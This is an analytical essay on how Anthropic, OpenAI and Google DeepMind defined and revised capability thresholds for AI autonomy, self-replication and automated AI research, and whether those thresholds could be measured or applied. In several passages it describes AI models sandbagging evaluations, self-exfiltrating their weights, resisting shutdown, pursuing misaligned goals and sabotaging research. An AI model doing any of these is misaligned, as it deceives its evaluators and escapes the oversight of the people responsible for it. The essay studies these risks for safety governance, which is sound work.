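# Could the First AI Autonomy and AI Research Thresholds Be Applied?

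## What the first thresholds said

A safety framework is a policy, published by an AI developer, that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and to mitigate those risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

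Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model has them. Many of the first thresholds concerned people who might misuse a model to build weapons or break into computers. Others concerned what a model might do with little human direction. One such ability is autonomous replication (also called autonomous replication and adaptation), in which a model obtains resources, runs copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Another is the automation of AI research, which could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. The three companies have since split, demoted or replaced most of their thresholds on autonomy and AI research. As far as the public record shows, no developer had declared by October 2026 that a model had crossed an upper threshold in either area.

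### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the day and ASL-3 the next step up in risk. Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy was weak in one respect, because the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs covered systems that nobody had built. It called this "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define each level before it trained models at the level below.

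Safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, limit what users can get from a model. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without the developer's filters. Security has to come first because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, even before the developer deploys the model.

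For safeguards to be in place before the harm, a test has to trigger while the model still lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned for this with a margin measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model of the same performance would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, with tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. If a model narrowly failed to trigger them and grew fourfold by the next round, it would be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level, leaving a margin of 1.5 times. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set both the interval and the buffer at sixfold, so a model that narrowly failed to trigger the tests could reach the dangerous level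 by the next round. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the interval at a doubling and stated no buffer. OpenAI relied on forecasts, applying its safeguards once it had reached a risk level or expected to reach it.

If a test gave a positive result before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and check whether the test had been set too cautiously. If so, the company would write a better test. Otherwise, it would resume training only after defining the next level and putting its security measures in place. If a model had already exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock access to the weights and consider deleting them.

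### The original wording

Anthropic (2024) dropped the replication threshold and added one for AI research, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the new threshold in two. The table lists these alongside the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds. Its last column shows whether each describes a task (something a tester can set and score), a job (a role a person holds, made up of many tasks) or an effect on the world (a change the model would cause, such as faster AI progress). This classification is an interpretation, and a few thresholds fit more than one category.

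| Developer and date | Threshold | Safeguard it triggered | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "Autonomous replication in the lab": "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", scored as a pass on half of a set of tasks | ASL-3: security against theft of the weights by non-state attackers; expert testing of the misuse safeguards before release | Task |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | To "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic"; alternatively, to "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least the ASL-3 security standard; Anthropic expected to need more, with a written case on misaligned goals | Job, or effect |
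| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: the entry-level researcher, alone | ASL-3 security standard and a written case on misaligned goals | Job |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI R&D-5: the dramatic acceleration, alone | At least the ASL-4 security standard, against theft by states; Anthropic expected to need a written case too | Effect |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Low: "can take discrete actions if explicitly instructed to do so" | None | Task |
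| OpenAI, December 2023 | Medium: can "robustly complete a diverse set of chained actions and acquire resources", or do well-specified coding tasks in a small repository | None; OpenAI could deploy the model | Task |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High: "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" that amount to a significant step towards self-improvement | Hardened security; no deployment until mitigations bring the risk down to Medium | Task |
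| OpenAI, December 2023 | Critical: can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild"; or "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security"; or "conduct AI research fully autonomously" | No further development until mitigations bring the risk down to High; dependable evidence of alignment | Task (replication, self-exfiltration) or job (research) |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy level 1: "autonomously acquiring resources and using them to run and sustain additional copies of itself" | Not yet assigned | Task |
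| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Machine Learning R&D level 1: could "significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely" | Not yet assigned | Effect |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Machine Learning R&D level 2: could take over the whole of AI research and development, with no human work left in it, "at a fraction of human labor costs" | Not yet assigned | Job, with an effect |

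### Anthropic: from replication to research

Anthropic's 2023 threshold included a scoring rule. The company listed five sample tasks as placeholders, involving setting up online services, getting past weak security in a test environment, retraining a small open model and adding a feature to existing software. Each task was meant to take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected anyone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. A model that passed half of the tasks crossed the threshold. The budget was about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time.

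This was a deliberately low bar. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to persist in the real world, or to get past even simple security around its own weights. The security safeguards were therefore aimed at human thieves. A stolen model could help with weapons, and there was a small chance that later improvements would let it survive and spread. Full replication appeared only in an early guess at ASL-4, which described a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, though focused human effort could still stop it. The guess also included a model whose weights would be "a massive boost" to a malicious AI programme.

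In October 2024, Anthropic changed the two-to-eight-hour tasks to software engineering tasks and made them a "checkpoint", which no longer triggered safeguards by itself. Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and would then begin testing for the full AI research threshold. A model would cross that new threshold if it either did a specified job or had a specified effect.

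The March 2025 revision gave each half its own name and safeguards. AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, covered full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It required the ASL-3 security standard and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) and explains how the company has reduced them.

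The AI R&D-5 threshold was numerical. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training contributed a factor of about 3. Together these multiply to roughly 35 a year. A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such progress in one. That would be a 1,225-fold (35²) increase in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, so the yearly figure of 35 is less certain than it looks.

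### OpenAI: one ladder for several dangers

OpenAI put replication, self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control) and AI research into a single category called model autonomy. It reasoned that a model needs autonomy to escape, improve itself or acquire resources. OpenAI described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

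A model moves from High to Critical when it goes from helping with research to controlling it. A High model would speed up AI research immediately, but in OpenAI's view it would not yet have shown that it could sustain improvements, and it would still depend on others for computing power. A Critical model could replicate, escape or do research alone. The ability to replicate or escape would make it very hard to control, and the ability to do research alone could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which each improvement makes the system better at improving itself. OpenAI's example of fully autonomous research was a model that finds and validates a twofold gain in compute efficiency without help.

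OpenAI also scored each model before mitigations, to decide how to secure it, and after them, to decide on release and further development. It could therefore still release a model that scored High before mitigations if restrictions, such as limiting access to trusted parties, brought the risk down to Medium. OpenAI published an illustrative scorecard with placeholder results, including tests in which a model tries to buy server space, complete freelance jobs, carry out long research engineering tasks or break through the defences around its own weights. It called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

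### Google DeepMind: thresholds without assigned safeguards

Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defined each as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm along a given path. Version 1.0 covered only paths that involved misuse. Even its autonomy level addressed bad actors using a model that could replicate itself. Google DeepMind left the danger of an AI system acting against people on its own to future work.

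Google DeepMind's framework listed five levels of security (0 to 4) and four of deployment safeguards (0 to 3) but did not match any of them to a threshold. The company would write a response plan once a model passed an early warning test. If the right safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols such as a more precise test. This commitment was looser than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because the framework required a plan when a model crossed a threshold but did not specify what the plan had to include.

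The three frameworks differed widely in where they placed replication outside the laboratory. It was OpenAI's highest autonomy threshold and Google DeepMind's only one, while Anthropic's first autonomy threshold was well below it. The research thresholds are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's example for its first research level was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress. On Anthropic's estimates, and if "pace" means the yearly growth rate, that would raise the algorithmic factor from 2.8 to 2.8³, or about 22, and total growth to about 277-fold a year. A model could then reach Google DeepMind's threshold and remain short of Anthropic's, which was thousandfold growth.

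### Dates of the revisions

All three companies presented their levels as provisional, and all three revised them.

- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic publishes version 1.0 of its policy.
- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes its framework as a beta.
- **17 May 2024:** Google DeepMind publishes version 1.0, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that day.
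- **15 October 2024:** Anthropic's version 2.0 turns the replication threshold into a checkpoint and adds the threshold on AI research.
- **4 February 2025:** Google DeepMind (2025) issues version 2.0, with thresholds for misuse and for deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' goals.
- **31 March 2025:** Anthropic's version 2.1 separates AI R&D-4 from AI R&D-5.
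- **15 April 2025:** OpenAI drops the Low and Medium levels, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* AI self-improvement becomes a tracked category, and long-range autonomy moves to a list of research categories that did not yet meet the criteria for tracking.
- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) dates a clarification of the new AI research threshold, which concerns a doubling of the rate of AI progress, to 2 April.

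Google DeepMind also issued version 3, which gave machine learning research its own section, and version 3.1, which added "Tracked Capability Levels" alongside the critical ones.

### What it takes to apply a threshold

A developer applies a threshold by making a determination, a formal decision on whether a model has crossed it. Under Anthropic's 2025 procedure, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on a written report. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision. Whoever decides needs a definition that two assessors would interpret the same way, a test that measures what it describes, and a result early enough to act on.

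Assessors are most likely to agree on Anthropic's 2023 threshold, since two people with the same tasks and transcripts should arrive at nearly the same score. The entry-level researcher threshold is harder to agree on. It is unclear whether "fully automate" allows for a human who answers a question once a week, and whether the job includes choosing what to work on or only carrying out what a senior colleague has chosen. Anthropic employees would know the job better than outsiders, but they could still differ on both points. One of OpenAI's Critical conditions raises a further problem, because whether a model can escape "under current prevailing security" depends on the security as well as the model. OpenAI could move a model back below that threshold by improving security.

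A test that can be scored can still measure the wrong thing. No developer can responsibly release a model to see whether it survives on its own, and testing one as a researcher for a year would take too long. Developers therefore use proxy evaluations, which stand in for capabilities that are too expensive, dangerous or vague to test directly. Anthropic's five tasks were a proxy for the beginnings of replication. Two later proxies for research ability are time horizon and uplift. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Uplift is how much faster or better people work with a model than without it. A proxy can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model might pass every short task but fail at a month-long project, or it might fail an artificial exercise it would never face outside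 the laboratory.

Timing is hardest for thresholds that describe an effect. A test can score a task before release, but nobody can observe a tripling of algorithmic progress until the model causing it has been at work for some time, and by then the safeguards are late. The wording of the thresholds shows that the companies had seen this problem. Google DeepMind's first research level concerned what a model "could" do if a laboratory deployed it widely, and Anthropic accepted a projected acceleration as well as an observed one. Both let a forecast stand in for a measurement, which brings back the disagreement between assessors. The task thresholds are easy to score, but they are much further from the danger than the effect thresholds are.

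### Showing a capability and ruling it out

One clear success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better elicitation (the prompting, tools and fine-tuning used to draw out the most a model can do) might turn the failure into a success. All three companies counted abilities that elicitation could bring out. Anthropic's ASL-3 capabilities included anything a model could reach with further training costing less than 1% of the original run, and OpenAI tested for the "worst known case". Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

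A safety framework depends on rule-outs. A rule-out is a determination, with stated evidence, that a model lacks the capability a threshold describes. A developer that wants to keep its existing safeguards needs one for each new model it has reason to test in full. From 2024 on, Anthropic required a rule-out to include an account of how the capability could lead to harm, tests that give strong evidence of its absence, proof that testers had made a serious effort to elicit it, and a forecast of what further training would change.

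The usual way to rule out a threshold is to test for an easier precursor. If a researcher's job requires the ability to complete tasks of two to eight hours, a model that cannot complete them cannot do the job, and Anthropic accepted failure at this checkpoint as sufficient to rule out the whole research threshold. Passing the checkpoint removes the evidence for ruling out the threshold, but does not provide evidence that the model can do the job. The same happens when a test saturates, meaning that models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or be used to rule out the threshold.

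There may be a long period in which a developer can neither reliably rule out that its models have crossed a threshold nor clearly demonstrate that they have, and a framework needs a rule for it. If Anthropic could not show to the required standard that a model had not crossed a threshold, it would act as though the model had, which meant stronger safeguards. It foresaw "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but could not be ruled out either. In OpenAI's worked example, by contrast, the safeguards begin once the chair of the advisory group accepts evidence that a model has reached the new level. A developer that waits for such evidence can carry on as before while the question is unresolved.

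### Three explanations

Why, then, has no developer declared an upper threshold crossed? There are three explanations, and the right one may differ from threshold to threshold.

- **The thresholds could not be measured:** no available test could settle whether a model had the ability, so a developer had no sound basis for a determination either way.
- **The thresholds were badly placed:** the ability they described did not match the danger, so a crossing would have called for safeguards that the model did not need, or would have come too late for the ones it did.
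- **The thresholds had not been reached:** the definitions and tests were good enough, and models still fell short of them.

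## The view that the thresholds could not be measured

The best evidence for this view comes from the developers. OpenAI made measurability a condition for tracking a risk when it broke up its model autonomy category in April 2025. Anthropic gave the state of model evaluation as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. General arguments also support the view: a test shows only the minimum a model can do, a job is more than a list of tasks, and outsiders cannot check a threshold that a company defines by comparison with its own staff.

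### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which OpenAI tests for before release and prepares safeguards against, and Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
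- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: there is a plausible threat model (an account of who or what would cause the harm, and how) that ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

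OpenAI applied these criteria and split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category because it posed the distinct risk of a rapid acceleration in capabilities that would be hard to follow, and because it needed different tests from the other two. Those were autonomous replication and long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI made both Research Categories because it considered their threat models "not yet sufficiently mature".

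This may not be a complaint about measurement. OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria the two capabilities failed. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that the Tracked Categories had "mature evaluations" and that it was still developing both threat models and evaluations for the Research Categories. In the framework itself, OpenAI wrote that some capabilities need more threat modelling "before they can be rigorously measured", which puts the threat model first. The measurable criterion also depends on a threat model, because a test has to track the potential for harm. A tester could accurately score whether a model rents a server and copies itself onto it, but the score would not meet the criterion until someone had worked out how the copies would go on to kill thousands of people.

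OpenAI's new definition of replication makes this harder to work out. The model must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all without using a capability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A model that spread by breaking into data centres would therefore fall at least partly under cybersecurity, and it is difficult to say how a model that sustained itself by other means would cause severe harm. The problem with long-range autonomy is that it matters mainly because it makes other dangers worse. To address this, OpenAI proposed requiring a report on safeguards against a misaligned model whenever a model reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

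Testers can break replication into tasks and score them. Self-improvement is much harder to score, because its High threshold compares a model's impact with giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI kept self-improvement, but if it had chosen by ease of measurement, it might well have kept replication instead. The 2025 split is therefore better evidence that the threat model was unfinished than that replication could not be measured.

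In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the wider danger in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European Union rules. The document covers "loss of control", which would seem to include a model replicating out of its developer's reach. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the new document did not by itself restore a replication threshold, but it does suggest that a company can assess a risk for which it has no agreed measure.

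### Anthropic's first year of testing

Anthropic's 2023 threshold came with tasks and a pass mark, so it should have been the easiest to apply. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to its policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy that listed them. Some of its tests had omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, it had not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety buffer.

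The missing buffer is the most serious of these for anyone who wants to apply a threshold. To set a test that triggers at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, a developer must predict, before the dangerous model exists, how much compute the dangerous ability requires and how a model with a sixth of that compute would score. Anthropic conceded that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, and said it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

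The change of tasks is weaker evidence that the thresholds could not be measured. Anthropic kept the same standard, work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and considered the new tasks a better test of it. When it announced the revised policy, Anthropic said its tests still showed that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. So in the first year it could test its models against the autonomy threshold and rule out that they had reached it, but it could not measure with confidence how far a given score was from the danger.

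Readers who commented on that announcement disagreed about how much the old policy had fixed. One complained that Anthropic had replaced a definite trigger, a pass on half of the tasks, with the judgement of its chief executive, who had a strong incentive to release models. Another replied that the old policy had never specified any test in full, and that the chief executive could only approve or reject a written case that a model had not crossed a threshold. The critic withdrew part of the complaint but still thought the link between test and safeguard had weakened, and suspected that Anthropic had been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along. Both were partly right, because the 2023 policy fixed the pass mark but left the company free to change the tasks, and a harder set of tasks would raise the threshold without any change to the policy's text.

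### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

Anthropic described a more general problem when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, and it did not think the science of model evaluation was advanced enough to settle the question.

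Its example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models arrive before they end.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite. The political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to put the higher-level safeguards in place. On the second, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strongest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible". Neither reason concerns measurement, since even with a perfect test Anthropic might have been unable to build the safeguards alone.

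Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he described a "grey zone" between the point where a company can no longer show that a risk is low and the point where it can persuade others that the risk is high. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case for low risk. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could be both early enough to protect people and clear enough to persuade governments to act.

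That episode also counts against the strongest form of the measurement view, because Anthropic applied a threshold that it could not measure precisely. Its rule was to add safeguards when it could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and it did so. A company can therefore act on a threshold it is uncertain about, unless it requires certainty first.

For AI research, Anthropic did not activate the safeguards. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming more difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", including a survey of 16 staff. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. The statement is the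 most direct evidence that a developer was losing the ability to measure an upper AI research threshold, although Anthropic did still rule the threshold out.

Karnofsky also described a pressure that could have produced the same record even if the thresholds could be measured. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed AI R&D-5, or the comparable threshold for biological and chemical weapons, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He thought this would have badly damaged the company and brought little public benefit, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but such pressure can influence judgments most when the evidence is ambiguous. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether an undeclared threshold reflects honest doubt or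 reluctance to accept the consequences of declaring it.

### What a failed test can prove

A test result is only a minimum, because better elicitation may later raise the model's score. OpenAI accepted this in 2025, writing that it regards any single round of elicitation "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and then even excellent elicitation tools would not reveal the true score. A developer needs a maximum to rule out a capability, so if no test can supply one, it seems that testing cannot rule out any capability.

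The reply is that a rule-out has only ever required strong evidence, not proof. A developer can test a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it the best tools available, and leave a margin for later improvements. Suppose a threshold is passing 50% of a set of tasks, and better tools have never raised a model's score by more than 20 percentage points after its release. A developer could then reasonably rule out the threshold for a model that scores 15%, but not for one that scores 40%. To address sandbagging, OpenAI proposed either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried.

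Margins work well while models are far below a threshold but stop working as models approach it. Developers also have to choose the right size of margin, and Anthropic's trouble with its sixfold buffer suggests that they do not know how to do this with much confidence. The lower-bound argument is therefore weak against the early rule-outs and considerably stronger against the recent ones.

However, the argument cannot explain why nobody has declared a crossing. To declare one, a developer only needs to show that a model's capability is at least above the threshold, not measure it exactly. OpenAI did this for a different capability, cybersecurity, in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. This means that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit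 them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had first said only that Astra might be at that level, and then gathered more evidence and ran more tests. It was already replacing the framework it used to make this judgment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. An upper threshold can evidently be applied when it describes a task with a visible result.

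### Why a job is harder to test than a task

The research thresholds mostly describe jobs. A researcher has to decide which problems are worth the time, notice when a result looks wrong, and use what they learned from a failed experiment months later. Test writers leave out most of this because they need tasks with a clear beginning and an answer they can score, so a model could pass every task and still be unable to do the job.

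Small error rates also accumulate over a long project. If a project has 50 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time and repairs none of its errors completes 0.98⁵⁰ of such projects, or about 36%. If the model repairs half of its errors, its failure rate per step falls to 1%, and it completes about 61%. In both cases, it would score 98% on a test that counted only first attempts at single steps. The numbers are invented, but they show why a high score on short tasks is weak evidence that a model can do months of work. Task scores can also understate what a model can do. A company might automate a job with a model that often fails on its first try, by running thousands of cheap attempts and keeping the best.

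One answer is to agree on a proxy in advance and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. The legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood is such a proxy. Some people drive badly below it and others drive tolerably above it, but the police can apply it. OpenAI similarly sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Time horizon could also serve as a proxy. OpenAI's scores are less binding than a legal limit, because its Safety Advisory Group may respond to a high score by asking for a deeper investigation, and the final determination rests on a judgement of all the evidence. Anthropic's original pass mark was closer to a legal limit, but Anthropic stopped using it as a trigger in 2024.

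A company can also observe how much of the job models are doing. If models had taken over all the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, its managers would presumably know, whatever the test scores were. But a developer needs a warning just before that point, when a model does nearly everything and people still check the results, and that stage is harder to recognise than full automation.

### Whether outsiders can check

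An outsider would also struggle to check a company's determination. AI R&D-4 refers to a researcher at Anthropic, and OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement refers to OpenAI's own researchers and how they worked in 2024. A reviewer would need to know what those people do day to day and how much they got done before the models arrived. Only the companies could have recorded that, and the comparison becomes harder each year as staff leave and fewer people work without AI.

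The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the 2026 rewrite made matters worse. The new policy lists its capability thresholds among what Anthropic calls recommendations for the whole industry, and for several of them the recommended standard is a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Mowshowitz asked who decides whether an argument is strong, and presumed that each company would judge its own. He agreed with another critic that a company that cannot trust its own measurements has shown that self-governance is failing. He also acknowledged the objection that a government given the decision could use its veto over releases for its own ends.

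Outside review is the obvious remedy, and both companies provide for some. OpenAI promised to work with third-party evaluators when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and such evaluators are available. Anthropic committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. In certain circumstances, it also committed to giving expert reviewers a full or nearly full version, which they would publicly assess. Its models did not yet require such a review in February 2026, but it was already running pilots. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

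Reviewers with that access could read the staff surveys, examine the test transcripts and ask why the company dismissed an awkward result. They could also define "fully automate" and hold the company to that definition from one model to the next, which would remove some of the ambiguity Anthropic complained about. They could not recover a productivity baseline that nobody recorded. Mowshowitz worried that their findings would also come too late, because companies were releasing models about every two months. Anthropic does have to update its risk analysis when it releases a new model, but it does the update itself.

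## The view that the thresholds were badly placed

Even a perfect measurement of a capability is of little use if the threshold is in the wrong place. A threshold may be so high that models become dangerous before they cross it, or so low that harmless models cross it. It may describe an ability that does little harm by itself, or combine several abilities that need different safeguards. Critics have made all four complaints about the early thresholds on autonomy and AI research, and the developers' revisions partly addressed them.

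### Too high: research can speed up while people still direct it

Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold, Google DeepMind's second research level and the research condition in OpenAI's 2023 Critical level all required a model to take over a job completely. Critics object that research could speed up greatly without meeting these thresholds, because people might still choose its direction.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI then does 80% of the work ten times faster while people do the other 20% at their usual pace. The AI's share falls from 80 days to 8 and the people's share stays at 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI's share took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed fivefold while people kept their share.

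A 3.6-fold speed-up would be very large by the companies' own standards. Anthropic set AI R&D-5 at a doubling of the pace of progress, and Google DeepMind's example for its first research level was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress. Progress would probably speed up less than the work, because experiments also need computing power and a faster team may spend longer waiting for chips. Still, a company could accelerate dramatically without fully automating anyone's job.

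Whether that company would have crossed the entry-level researcher threshold depends on who does the remaining 20%. If senior staff do all of it, by choosing projects and judging results, entry-level researchers have nothing left to do and the company has crossed the threshold. If every researcher still spends a day a week correcting the model, no job is fully automated and the company has not crossed it, even though research is moving just as fast.

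In 2025, OpenAI raised its own top research threshold. Its new Critical level for self-improvement requires either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this level "super high". He pointed out that if a generation takes about four weeks, a company that waits several months to confirm the speed-up will have gone through three more generations, and probably at least four, because each new model would help to build the next. He acknowledged that OpenAI meant the second condition only as a backstop.

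OpenAI does have a lower level, High, which requires only that a model help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career assistant would. Mowshowitz noted that a model can do that without being able to do the assistant's job, and guessed that such help would speed up work by 50% to 100%. He objected to the 2024 baseline because models in April 2025 were already close to High when compared with how people worked in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical commentary on the same document, nevertheless judged the High level "not too high", on the grounds that models below it are not frightening in this respect.

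The High level seems low enough, but it triggers very little. OpenAI requires only stronger security at High, and a halt to development at Critical until it has worked out suitable safeguards. A model that made research 3.6 times faster would be well past High but could still fall short of Critical. The second commentary tentatively suggested that using such a model inside the company should trigger safeguards against misaligned models. Only a High rating in cybersecurity clearly triggered those safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) partly addresses this kind of gap, since it says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level.

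OpenAI has since described the danger as gradual. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but that people may struggle to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it. If so, safeguards should increase with the share of the work that AI does, and a threshold at 100% comes too late.

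### What the entry-level researcher threshold would have added

A related dispute concerned what Anthropic would have to do once a model crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold. The March 2025 policy attached two safeguards to the threshold: the ASL-3 security standard and a written case on misaligned goals. Anthropic activated the security standard within two months because of the risk that a model might help people make weapons, so crossing the threshold would add only the written case.

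In an online discussion of the policy, a member of Anthropic's staff described AI R&D-4 as an ASL-4 threshold that would mandate further protections. A reader replied that, under the policy's wording, crossing the threshold would require only the written case, with no new security or deployment measures. The reader was right about security, because the policy reserved the ASL-4 security standard for AI R&D-5. But crossing AI R&D-4 would still have some consequence, as the staff member said, and the written case addresses a danger that security against theft does not.

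Another participant thought Anthropic had matched its safeguards to the wrong thresholds. They considered ASL-3 reasonable for a model that could do two-to-eight-hour software tasks, which models seemed close to doing by then, but inadequate once a company could run an unlimited number of automated researchers in parallel. They also wanted Anthropic to practise applying its policy at a lower threshold before the stakes became so high.

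This complaint is persuasive. An automated researcher would be far more valuable to a thief than a model that can only help with a day's programming, yet the policy required the same minimum security for both. Anthropic could have chosen to exceed the minimum, but a safety framework exists so that outsiders do not have to rely on the company's choices.

The dispute also bears on why Anthropic never declared the threshold crossed. The pressure Karnofsky described applied to AI R&D-5. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a written case, and Anthropic had published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 without declaring the threshold crossed. Anthropic may have had other reasons to avoid the declaration, such as the publicity, but the burden of new safeguards was probably not a major reason.

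### Too low: triggers that harmless models could meet

The opposite complaint, that the bar was too low, applies to the earliest triggers, such as the two-to-eight-hour tasks in Anthropic's 2023 replication threshold. OpenAI's Medium level for model autonomy included renting a server or completing a small freelance job. A model could do all of these tasks and still pose little risk.

On this view, short tasks leave out most of what makes an autonomous model dangerous. In a software engineering test, a person chooses the task, supplies the computer and checks the result. A model that does well may be useful to paying customers and still be unable to keep itself running for a week without human help.

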